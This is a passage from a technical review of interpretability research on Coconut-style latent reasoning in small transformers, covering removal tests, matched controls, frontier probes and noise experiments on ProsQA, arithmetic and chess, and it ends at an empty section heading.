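Zhu and colleagues say that the levelling-off at about 60 matches Theorem 1. One reason to doubt this is that the logits also levelled off in the answer stage, even though the theory predicts unlimited growth there. A plateau in a trained model can therefore have causes that the theory leaves out.

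Thought 1 raises a more serious problem. When the model produces it, the reached set contains only the root, and each of the root's neighbours has exactly one incoming edge from it. The demonstrated node therefore always ties for the highest in-degree, with $d_\star = d_{\max} = 1$. Theorem 1 then predicts that $\mu$ grows without limit under the path loss, but $\mu$ plateaus in the experiment.

This depends on what the paper means by step 1. It describes step 1 as producing the first thought, which conflicts with its definition of frontier edges at step $c$ as those whose sources are exactly $c$ steps from the root. If the definition were right, the in-degrees could differ and the theorem could predict a plateau. The first description is more likely to be right, because the measurements end at step 4 and the longest problems need four thoughts. The attention measurements in *Reasoning by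 Superposition* have the same offset of one.

If the first description is right, the difference between the two losses is also unexplained. The frontier loss pushes $\mu$ up when newly reached nodes have a higher in-degree than the model's predictions. At the root, every newly reached node has an in-degree of one, as does the demonstrated node. Both losses therefore give the same equation for $\mu$ in the simplified model, and the two curves should coincide, but in the experiment one levelled off and the other kept rising.

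The training method doesn't easily explain the plateau either. Zhu and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With 14,785 problems, batches of 256 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, this shrinkage adds up to only about 0.9% over the first 150 epochs.

One possible cause is that, in the full model, the path loss depends on how the root's neighbours share the probability, while the frontier loss depends only on their total. The simplified model can't represent this difference. When several neighbours are plausible, the path loss can't fall close to zero, so training on it keeps adjusting the balance among them, and very large logits could make that balance hard to maintain. The published measurements don't test this because they average over all frontier edges. Tracking how much the logits differ within the frontier would be more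 informative.

### Does μ have to stay bounded?

A bound on the logit gap means little if the bound is very large. If every head had a gap of 60, a frontier edge would get about $10^{26}$ times the attention of any other edge, so the softmax output would be practically the same as with an infinite gap.

The actual attention is probably less extreme. In the earlier measurements, reachable edges got only about 50 times as much attention as unreachable ones at step 1, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 4. Those measurements come from a different training run, and averaging can hide extreme heads, but they are hard to reconcile with a typical logit gap of 60 in one head.

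The scale of the measurement may account for this. The follow-up doesn't specify, in its experiment section or Appendix E, whether the gap is a sum or an average over the eight heads, or whether it includes GPT-2's usual division by a constant, which would be $\sqrt{96}$ here. If 60 is a sum, the average gap per head is 7.5, which gives a ratio of about 1,800. If it is an average before the division, the effective gap is about 6.1 and the ratio about 460.

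In a softmax layer, a large logit gap between frontier edges and other edges is harmless by itself, because matching edges with equal logits still get equal attention.

The main risk is uneven weights among frontier nodes, because the softmax magnifies the differences, as it would in the construction without its MLP. If a node with full weight gives its edges a logit of 60, a node with 10% less weight gives its edges 54, and they receive about 400 times less attention. With a logit of 7.5, the same 10% difference would only halve the attention. A model with very strong matching can therefore explore several branches at once only if their weights are almost equal, and its MLP might equalize them.

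A working search doesn't seem to depend on the index-matching logit $\mu$ staying bounded. The most direct evidence is that with the frontier version of the breadth-first loss, the gap kept growing and the model still answered 99.0% of the test questions. Theorem 2 also requires only that $\mu$ is positive, and the construction with a filtering MLP works better the larger its strength is. A bounded logit may still describe what the path loss produces in some cases.

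Gu and Fu similarly find in their analysis that fully saturated softmax attention can produce exactly the equal-weight sum over the next reached set, if the layer adds the new nodes with the right overall weight. Their best-trained models also had the stronger matching. In one four-step test, the last layer's attention strength was 16.7 with a loss at every step and 3.5 with a loss only at the end.

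Paths rarely merge in their graphs, so almost every new node has only one incoming edge. Under Theorem 1, $\mu$ would then grow without limit even with the path loss. ProsQA graphs have about 1.6 edges per node, so paths merge much more often, and in-degree can matter from the second thought on.

### How much guidance the training gives

No target in Coconut training lists several branches, but the training stages still provide a lot of guidance because the model learns the search one step at a time.

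Gu and Fu show how much a loss at every step can help. With a loss only on the final thought, the training signal for a layer of nodes weakens with every later step, because each step mixes that layer's contribution with those of many new nodes. If nodes have four outgoing edges on average and the search takes ten steps, the first layer's signal shrinks by a factor of about 256, according to their formula. In their three-step experiment, the last thought had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the ideal sum with losses at every step, but only about 0.36 with a loss only at the end. This is consistent with the failure of Hao and colleagues' models trained only on questions and final answers.

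But Gu and Fu's losses compare the thought at each step with the whole set of reached nodes, so they specify exactly what the model should represent. Coconut's target at each step is a single node. Gu and Fu's experiments therefore explain why intermediate targets matter, but not why training on a single-node target produces a thought that represents several nodes.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through gradient flow and apply it to new graphs. The prompt format is nearly the same as Zhu and colleagues', and the training data are also symmetric under relabelling. But the model trains on written traces of the search itself, including dead ends and backtracking, whereas a Coconut model trains only on the successful path.

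In the latent case, the simplest reason is still the model's uncertainty about the next node, and Theorem 1 adds a mechanism for one strength in one layer. Theorem 1 and Gu and Fu's analysis both assume that the first layer already copies edges, so neither explains how a model learns to copy edges while also learning to follow them.

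## Do trained models need their latent thoughts?

Even if a latent thought holds a set of nodes and attention follows their edges, the answer may not depend on either, because the model can still see the whole prompt when it answers. In the removal test, researchers delete the thoughts and see whether the answer changes. For the example graph, they would delete thoughts 1 to 3 and put the answer marker directly after the root. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the marker would then copy the root instead of thought 3. S, G, Y and the marker itself would each have a weight of one, so G would no longer stand out as the answer.

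Some researchers instead stop the thoughts early, or keep their positions but replace each thought with an average over many questions. The average carries no information about the specific question, but it still resembles the model's usual thoughts.

If accuracy holds, the model doesn't need its thoughts, though it may still use them when they are present. A drop in accuracy means either that the thoughts carried something necessary or that the model can't handle a sequence unlike any in its training. On ProsQA, fine-tuned models lose almost no accuracy, while small models trained from scratch lose most of it.

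### Fine-tuned models on ProsQA

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and of three sizes of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. They then removed the thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers the model considered more probable. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Written steps | Coconut | Coconut without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 85.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
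| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest drop in accuracy is 1.0 point, or three of the 300 validation questions. Each figure comes from a single training run, but other groups found similar results. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from their Coconut version of GPT-2, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the model after zero to five of its usual six thoughts. Their GPT-2 gave the same answer with no thoughts as with all six on every test question. By contrast, a GPT-2 that wrote out its steps needed an average of 92% of them to reach the answer it gave after all of them.

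To see when the answer appears, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the same node probabilities as in their models trained from scratch. On five-step questions, the model that wrote out its steps put most of the probability on the next node of the path, and the probability shifted to the final answer only at the end. In the Coconut model, the final answer dominated from the start. They conclude that the model finds the answer in one pass and then copies it through the thoughts. Each thought might instead compute the answer again from the prompt, which would look the same in these measurements, but under either explanation the thoughts don't advance a search.

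Dilgren and Wiegreffe use their result to reinterpret the apparent search tree in Hao and colleagues' case study. The tree's probabilities were for the next written step, which the model had been trained to produce. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that Hao and colleagues would have found that the model needed no thoughts if they had forced a final answer instead. That seems right about the final answer. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe also suggest that the node on which the thoughts concentrate is already the final answer, which doesn't fit the published example, where the leading words were intermediate nodes.

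GPT-2 may need its thoughts for a few questions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 of 500 test questions (3.4%) that it answered correctly only with them. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing the thoughts did not lower accuracy. If the model got 99% of the test questions right with its thoughts, removing them would lose 17 correct answers and fix at most five wrong ones, so accuracy should drop by at least 2.4 points. The two results probably come from different sets of questions or different scoring. On these 17 questions, the model gave the final answer a probability of only about 25% to 35% during the thoughts, so the thoughts may matter when the first pass leaves the model unsure.

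Both groups got similar results on PrOntoQA, an older set of "is-a" questions with fewer distracting paths. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model, the correct label's share of the probability was about 93% before the first thought, about 60% during the thoughts, and high again afterwards. But PrOntoQA is a poor test of search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the node with the most outgoing edges solves every question in it, and a model could find that node by counting how often the prompt mentions each name. They don't report such a rule for ProsQA.

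### Where Coconut's advantage comes from

If the thoughts are unnecessary, they can't explain why Coconut does so much better than ordinary training. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, a GPT-2 trained to answer ProsQA questions directly scored 76.0%, one that wrote out its steps scored 74.2%, and Coconut scored 98.0%. But the comparison isn't equal, because Coconut trained for 50 epochs and the other two for 25. Coconut also learns from the written solutions in its early stages, while the model that answers directly never sees them.

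To make the training equal, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three ways: directly, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. The training loss was the sum of the three modes' losses, and marker tokens indicated which mode to use. GPT-2 scored 94.2% with direct answers, 88.2% with written steps and 94.2% with latent thoughts. Llama 3.2 1B, a larger pretrained model, scored 99.8%, 98.4% and 99.8%.

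Direct answers therefore gained 18 points from the shared training, and Coconut's lead over them disappeared. The improvement comes from what the model learns during training, and computing the thoughts at answer time adds nothing.

Latent training may still be useful. The direct mode shares all its weights with the latent mode, so practice with latent thoughts may have taught the model to answer in one pass. The written solutions alone could also have taught it this. Training a model on only direct answers and written steps, for the same number of epochs, would distinguish between these two explanations.

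### Arithmetic

The same methods give a very different result on arithmetic word problems, so the removal test can detect thoughts that matter. When Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from a Coconut model trained on arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought for its position. GPT-2's accuracy didn't change on ProsQA, but on arithmetic it fell 26 points from 33.1%. With early stopping, the arithmetic model needed an average of 54% of its thoughts before it first gave its final answer, and 69% before the answer stopped changing.

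Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for the steps of a solution inside the thoughts. They listed the ten tokens that each thought most strongly predicted, then worked backwards from the answer to check whether the numbers needed for each step appeared in earlier thoughts. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they found the complete reference solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also let the steps use numbers from the question. For three other models, the last figure was between 65% and 71%. Solutions to other problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so the lists weren't so long that they would match any solution.

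They then changed a number in the question and checked whether the number in the thought changed as expected. In 67% of the problems that GPT-2 answered correctly, they found a chain of steps in which every step passed all three such checks. This suggests that the thoughts follow one solution in compressed form. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that it doesn't prove that the answer depends on those particular numbers.

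Even in arithmetic, a model that depends on its latent thoughts doesn't necessarily gain from them. In the models with three modes, GPT-2 scored 22.4% with direct answers, 22.1% with Coconut's latent thoughts and 41.3% with written steps. CODI, which trains latent thoughts by aligning the model's hidden states with those of a model that writes out its steps, did somewhat better, scoring 33.7% with latent thoughts and 27.8% with direct answers. A model trained only to answer after latent thoughts may fail without them simply because it was never trained to answer any other way.

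### Larger models and chess

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on PrOntoQA to reason in writing or with five latent thoughts. Then they gave them MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and swapped the reasoning between questions at random. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap, and how many answers changed:

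| Model | Written steps | Answers changed | Latent thoughts | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Thoughts from another question should mislead a model that relies on them, but accuracy hardly changed. The thoughts still had some effect, since 8% to 23% of answers changed. The contrast with written steps is less informative than it seems, because written steps from another question may state a different answer. The models had also learned to produce thoughts on PrOntoQA, while many exam questions test knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning.

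In a steering experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise a personality trait in the hidden states, then shifted either the written steps or the latent thoughts just enough to change the classifier's output. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the written steps raised the share of answers with the intended personality from 26% to 100%, while shifting the thoughts raised it only from 3% to 3.75%. Written steps were also easier to steer in a similar test on unsafe requests. These results are only weak evidence about search, because there is no reason to expect a vector that holds graph nodes to encode a personality.

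Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on data with built-in shortcuts. In one experiment, option C was the correct answer to 75% of the MMLU training questions. After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test set were C, compared with about 30% after normal training. In another experiment, they added a passage hinting at the right answer to every training question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The model then answered almost all questions correctly when the passage hinted at the right answer, almost none when it hinted at a wrong one, and 13% without a passage.

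Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts encourage shortcuts, but any model might learn to rely on such strong hints. Their only comparison with written reasoning is the first epoch of the same training run, before latent thoughts are introduced. Errors caused by the hints rose from 20% after that epoch to nearly 100% after the second, but by then the model had also seen the biased data twice.

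*The Weight of Silence* shows why a collapse in performance can be misleading. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter chess model with four latent thoughts. Before reinforcement learning, 48% of its moves were legal, both with its own thoughts and with averaged ones. Removing the thoughts lowered this to 44%, but replacing them with zeros lowered it to 1%. Averaged thoughts worked just as well as the model's own, so the model doesn't need the content of its thoughts, and the collapse must come from the zeros being unfamiliar. The pattern was the same after reinforcement learning, with 58% of moves legal with its own thoughts, 58% with averaged thoughts, 57% without thoughts and 9% with zeros.

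This model found the best move only about 10% of the time, no better than picking legal moves at random, so its thoughts may have had little useful content. Kshirsagar also describes Switch, a mathematics model that lost 19 points when it skipped its latent steps on problems it had solved with them.

### Can a model use thoughts that it doesn't need?

Removing part of a model shows whether the model can work without it, but not what that part does in normal use, because a network can often produce the same output in several ways. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that their models might still search when the latent thoughts are present, or while reading the prompt.

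Aswal and colleagues tested this possibility by finding the directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive and amplifying them by a factor of up to 100. On graph questions, this changed the Coconut model's answers significantly more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree, and that thoughts a model can do without may still be able to affect its answers.

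But such strong amplification produces vectors that would never occur in normal use. In another test, they gave the model a different question and restored only the thoughts from the original one. On graph questions, this didn't bring back the original answer at all. If the model normally read the answer from its thoughts, replacing them with an uninformative average should have lowered its accuracy, but on ProsQA it did not. In fine-tuned models, the thoughts may be able to influence the answer, but in normal use they seem to have almost no effect on it.

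### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also removed the thoughts from models that they trained from scratch with Zhu and colleagues' method. All had a width of 768 and eight attention heads. The main results come from one model at each depth, and an appendix gives averages over three random seeds:

| Layers | With thoughts | Without | With (three seeds) | Without (three seeds) |
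|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% | 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% | 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
| 12 | 91.2% | 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

The two-layer models clearly depend on their thoughts, but the size of the drop in accuracy is misleading. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so a model that scores 13.8% must often produce something that isn't a candidate. The test on fine-tuned models compared only the two candidates, and by that measure the two-layer model would probably score around 50% without its thoughts. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, because these models were never trained to answer without thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with averaged ones would be a fairer test here too.

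The paper is inconsistent about depth. Its main text says that deeper models don't learn shortcuts, while the appendix says that they can extract the answer without thoughts. The 8- and 12-layer models in the main results can't be among the three seeds averaged in the appendix, because their accuracies are too far from those averages. With their thoughts, they were also much more accurate than the appendix models. Without them, they lost 42 and 57 points, while the appendix models lost only 15 and 17.

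The same pattern appears when the width varies. With two layers and a width of 128, accuracy was 67.1% with thoughts and 60.6% without. At a width of 256, it was 75.4% with thoughts and 27.2% without. At 384, it was 91.6% with thoughts, far higher than Zhu and colleagues' model got at that width. In every setting where the models averaged more than 90% with thoughts, they lost at least 33 percentage points without them.

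So the smaller gap in deep models may mostly reflect failed training, since removing the thoughts barely lowers the accuracy of a model that never learned the search. There is also some evidence of a real shortcut. On three-step problems, the final answer appeared early in the 8- and 12-layer models, without the intermediate nodes appearing first. But models trained from scratch averaged no more than about 73% without thoughts in any of these settings, whereas the fine-tuned models got 92% to 100%.

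### What separates the two results

The two groups of models differ in several ways at once:

| Difference | From-scratch models | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Usually 2 layers | 12 layers | 2 to 12 layers, from scratch |
| Pretraining | None | English text | None that changes only this |
| Vocabulary | 40 symbols | About 50,000 tokens | None that changes only this |
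| Curriculum | One node per stage, then the answer | Remaining written steps and the answer | Some variants in both groups |

In the construction, each pass advances the search by only one step, so a two-layer model that works this way can't finish a three-step search without thoughts. GPT-2 has ten more layers, which could in principle follow further edges within the same pass. Its success without thoughts therefore doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which is about what two layers can do with thoughts. But depth alone doesn't explain the difference, because the best 12-layer model trained from scratch still needed its thoughts.

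Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the cause, and they ran experiments on models without any latent training to support this. They used Soft Thinking, a method that feeds a model a weighted average of its most likely next tokens instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, replacing an average with its most likely token barely changed the hidden states. The original and changed states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The averages were already close to single tokens, with about as much uncertainty as a 95-to-5 split between two tokens. When they gave 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weight, the hidden states still came close to those for the single most likely token by the middle layers.

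They also fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. In the final layers, the fully trained model's predictions narrowed to a few tokens, and this narrowing developed gradually during pretraining. With random weights, the predictions stayed almost evenly spread.

This is weak evidence that pretraining prevents search in latent thoughts. A network with random weights spreads its predictions whatever its input, so it doesn't necessarily preserve the mixture any better. A model could also confidently predict one node while still holding many others. These models had never learned to use mixtures, while a Coconut model trains on its own thoughts.

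Differences in vocabulary have received less attention. In the models trained from scratch, each node is one token, but GPT-2 splits an invented name such as "lempus" into several. A sum of the token embeddings for different names would mix up their pieces, which might make a one-pass solution easier to learn than a search through latent thoughts.

Hao and colleagues' curriculum requires the model to give the final answer at every stage, while Zhu and colleagues' requires it only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a variant from scratch that first learned to write out its steps. It still held several candidate nodes, so learning to write out steps first doesn't by itself stop a model from holding several candidates.

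Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 with examples from other training stages mixed in 30% of the time. When this model's latent thoughts were removed, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.8% on graph questions but rose from 30.8% to 39.1% on arithmetic. The arithmetic improvement was probably because the model was still trained on written solutions and could use them instead.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained four-layer models from scratch without the curriculum or the written steps. The training set had 400,000 graph questions of three to six steps. The models used six latent thoughts on each question and were trained only on the final answer. Hao and colleagues' models had gained nothing from such training, but they were trained on fewer than 18,000 questions. Cheng and Zhang's latent models were almost perfect on new questions of the same length. On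 questions of seven to twelve steps, they did better than models that answered directly or wrote out their steps.

When answering, one of Cheng and Zhang's latent models could attend only to its thoughts, while the other could also attend to the prompt. They replaced a thought with one from a matched question whose right answer was the other candidate. This clearly redirected the first model's answer, at steps that fit a search outward from the root, but the effect was less clear in the second. Access to the prompt may therefore make a model rely less on its thoughts, even without pretraining.

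## Can search-like patterns appear without a latent search?

Much of the evidence for a latent search consists of patterns, such as probability spread over several nodes or attention that follows their edges. The model may produce such a pattern but reach the answer some other way, or the measuring method may create the pattern. One way to check is to train a matched control, a model that is trained the same way except for the feature that supposedly causes the pattern. If the control shows the pattern too, that feature isn't necessary for it.

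The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions is older than work on latent thoughts. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of an input's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined. They proposed four tests, one of which compares learned attention with uniform attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended replacing attention with methods designed to measure each input's importance.

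A similar debate concerned probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's hidden vectors. A probe can succeed by learning the task itself rather than reading the property from the vectors, so *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) also tested probes on random labels that only the probe could learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need baselines but objected that the best model for such a task memorises the labels. Researchers still use random labels, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does so to check whether a probe merely recognises where in a chain of reasoning a hidden state comes from.

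### Coconut without feedback

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on ProsQA in several ways. Their main control uses Coconut's prompt format and staged curriculum, but the input at each thought position is a learned vector that is the same for every question, instead of the hidden vector from the previous position. The model can still compute at these positions because they attend to the prompt.

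Another control is the version trained with other stages mixed in, which keeps the feedback but disturbs the curriculum. The table gives the accuracy of the GPT-2 versions on the 500 test questions:

| Version | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| No feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Written steps | 79.0% | – |

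The model without feedback got only 13 fewer questions right than Coconut and did far better than the model that wrote out its steps. Most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA therefore doesn't come from feedback, which agrees with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's finding that the advantage comes from the training. Feedback seems to matter more on arithmetic, where Coconut scored 35.7% and the model without feedback scored 26.4%.

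The control isn't perfectly matched to Coconut. It trained on ProsQA in batches of 128 rather than 256, so it made twice as many updates in the same number of epochs. The published margins of error come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Only the mixed-stage version clearly lost accuracy without its thoughts. It answered 32 questions correctly only when it had its thoughts, and 11 only when it didn't. This loss didn't recur in Llama, where all four versions with thought positions scored at least 99.6% with or without thoughts.

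### The frontier probe

Aswal and colleagues looked for a search by applying the method of Hao and colleagues' case study to the whole test set. After $k$ thoughts, they supplied the word "Every" and measured the probability of each node $k$ steps from the root. (With no thoughts, they measured the nodes one step from the root.) If feedback drives a search, the probability should first spread over several nodes and later concentrate on those that lead to the target.

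The table shows how often the most probable of these nodes led to the target:

| Thoughts | Coconut | No feedback | Mixed stages | GPT-2 before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8% | 65.1% | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% | 57.7% |

Coconut and the model without feedback both show the expected rise. In both, the probability given to correct nodes also rises, while its spread narrows. On a scale where 1 means an even spread and 0 means all the probability is on one node, the spread fell from 0.47 after one thought to 0.14 after four in Coconut, and from 0.51 to 0.13 in the model without feedback. The Llama versions behaved similarly. The figures for four thoughts come from only 182 questions, because few graphs have two or more nodes that far out.

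The probe might show this rise even if the thoughts never changed, because it checks more distant nodes after each thought. Suppose the example graph had one more edge, D→H, and every thought simply predicted the answer, G. The probe would check A and B after one thought, C and D after two, and G and H after three. It would find nothing after the first two thoughts and almost all the probability on the correct node, G, after the third.

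In both models, the thoughts hardly changed from one step to the next, which also fits this explanation. Copying the previous thought predicted 99.2% of the variation in Coconut's next thought and 99.9% in the control's. In the theoretical construction, by contrast, every thought changes until the search has found all the reachable nodes. Measuring the probability of nodes at each distance after each thought would show whether the frontier moves.

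Another problem is that Coconut and the control gave the root's neighbours almost no probability after one thought (the published total rounds to zero). The 65% in the table therefore reflects only which of several very improbable nodes ranked first.

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason. When given fewer latent steps than usual, a trained Coconut model often wrote the final answer straight away instead of the remaining reasoning steps. The paper suggests that the later training stages, which have more latent thoughts and less text, make the model lose the ability to continue in text. A probe that makes such a model continue with "Every" therefore requires text that the model no longer produces.

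Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to train their model on the earlier stages. The mixed-stage version is therefore closer to their model than the standard one, and it gave the root's neighbours 97% of the probability after one thought. Its probabilities became more concentrated between the first and second thoughts, as in the original study. But the later rise was missing, and after four thoughts its top choice was right less often. Aswal and colleagues didn't train a mixed-stage model without feedback, so the model most like Hao and colleagues' lacks a matched control.

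Still, the mixed-stage version gives reason to doubt the original interpretation. It assigned 95% of the probability to the root's neighbours before the first thought, so the model can find them directly from the prompt. Their presence after one thought therefore doesn't show that that step produced them.

Even the word "Every" may bias the result. In the prompt, "Every" comes before the source of an edge, so a model that copies phrases from the prompt would give more probability to nodes with many outgoing edges and less to dead ends. Cheng and Zhang found that, in graphs generated as in ProsQA, the root's neighbours that lead to the answer tend to have more outgoing edges than the others. Copying may therefore be why GPT-2 did so well with no thoughts even before fine-tuning. It could also explain the low probability of sterpus in Hao and colleagues' example, since "Every sterpus" never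 occurs in the prompt.

The same gap between what researchers can read from a thought and what the model needs appears in arithmetic. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 models, the most probable token at a thought position matched an intermediate result 62% of the time in the control without feedback and 45% of the time in Coconut, yet Coconut solved more problems.

### What changes the answer

Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing to see what affects the answer. While the model answered a partner question, they restored the thoughts or other hidden states from the original question and measured how far each change moved the output back towards the original.

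For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the KL divergence between the outputs (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) averaged 15.3. Restoring the whole prompt reduced it to 1.6. Restoring all the thoughts reduced it only to 14.2, no more than restoring the single marker before them did. In the Llama version, restoring the thoughts at some layers moved the output further from the original.

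Even a model with a real latent search might not return the original answer in this test, because the partner question usually has different candidates. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the original thoughts would supply G and the prompt would supply the partner's candidates, so G would tie with those candidates instead of winning. G's probability would still rise, so restoring the thoughts should produce a clear partial recovery, but the fine-tuned model shows very little recovery.

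Aswal and colleagues found that the thoughts had a small but measurable effect on graph questions when they restored only the output of a layer's attention or MLP part, instead of the whole hidden state.

Amplifying the directions to which the loss is most sensitive had a larger effect. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, about 12 of the 768 dimensions were enough to describe these directions, which accounted for only 2.6% of a thought's length. Removing them left accuracy at 98.0%. Making them 10 times as large changed 0.2% of the answers, but making them 100 times as large changed 34.4%, compared with 1.2% for random directions. The model is unusually sensitive to these few directions, because random directions would normally account for about 12% of a vector's length, and amplifying them therefore changed the thought more.

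But this sensitivity isn't specific to feedback. In the control without feedback, making the most sensitive directions 100 times as large changed 49.4% of the answers.

The Llama version of Coconut was far more sensitive. Multiplying the chosen directions by only 5 changed half its answers, even though this altered each thought by less than a tenth of its length. An unnaturally large vector can't explain the changed answers, but they don't show that the directions represent nodes either. For example, about half the answers would change if the multiplication made the model always choose the candidate in the same position.

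Attention to the thoughts is no better as evidence of a latent search. Aswal and colleagues measured how much the marker just before the answer attends to the thoughts, averaged over all layers and heads. On graph questions, the GPT-2 version of Coconut gave them little attention. But GPT-2 with no training on latent thoughts gave considerable attention to thought positions when the researchers inserted them into the prompt.

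Cui and colleagues looked at the ten tokens that received the most attention for each part of an answer, excluding the attention sink. In their ProsQA example, all of these tokens came from the question, while in an arithmetic example most were latent thoughts. These are single examples, but the ProsQA one agrees with the low average for Coconut.

The answer can depend on the thoughts even when average attention to them is low. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If just one of them copied the last thought, as one head does in Zhu and colleagues' construction, it would add less than one percentage point to the average.

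### Noise and a repaired version of Coconut

Cui and colleagues compared four ways of training latent thoughts, which differ in how closely the training controls the thoughts. Coconut and CODI guide the thoughts only indirectly. SIM-CoT also requires a decoder to reconstruct the matching written step from each thought, and CoLaR trains the thoughts to match compressed versions of the written tokens.

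On ProsQA, the accuracy of the first three methods barely changed when the researchers reduced the number of latent steps, even to zero. Only CoLaR fell to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The researchers also added random noise to the latent input just before the answer. The noise was more than 100 times as long as a typical latent vector. The table gives ProsQA accuracy before and after:

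| Method | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8% → 89.0% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | 80.8% → 80.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6% → 75.6% | 100.0% → 97.6% |
| CoLaR | 77.5% → 46.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written steps | 81.0% → 0.0% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

The paper's figures for Coconut on GPT-2 are inconsistent, since its appendix gives 97.8% with noise as well. Either figure shows that the model can answer most questions without usable thoughts.

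The comparison with the model that writes out its steps is not entirely fair. For that model, the noise went into the token immediately before the answer, and accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. The noise probably stopped the model from writing a proper answer at all, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model depended on its written steps.

Cui and colleagues also changed Coconut's training to keep the model from forgetting earlier stages. At each stage, they mixed in examples from all previous stages, with more from recent ones. This raised GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic from 34.1% to 41.1%.

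On ProsQA, the change alone did little to make the model depend on its thoughts. They therefore made a second change, so that in the early stages the model had to predict only the next step and not the remaining steps and the answer:

| Training on ProsQA | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Earlier stages mixed in | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Only the next step as target | 93.6% | 93.8% |
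| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

The repaired model is a pretrained GPT-2, so pretraining alone doesn't prevent a model from depending on its latent thoughts. Zhu and colleagues' models, trained from scratch, also depend on theirs, and they too learned to predict only the next node until the final stage. The curriculum may therefore explain more of the difference between results for small and pretrained models than Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest.

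It is still unclear what the repaired model's thoughts contain. Its 4.4% accuracy under noise is again far below guessing, so the noise may mainly have disrupted the form of the answer. Cui and colleagues didn't look for a frontier in this model either. Replacing each thought with an average one and applying the frontier probe would show much more clearly whether the training had produced a search.

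### Does the model drop candidates too early?

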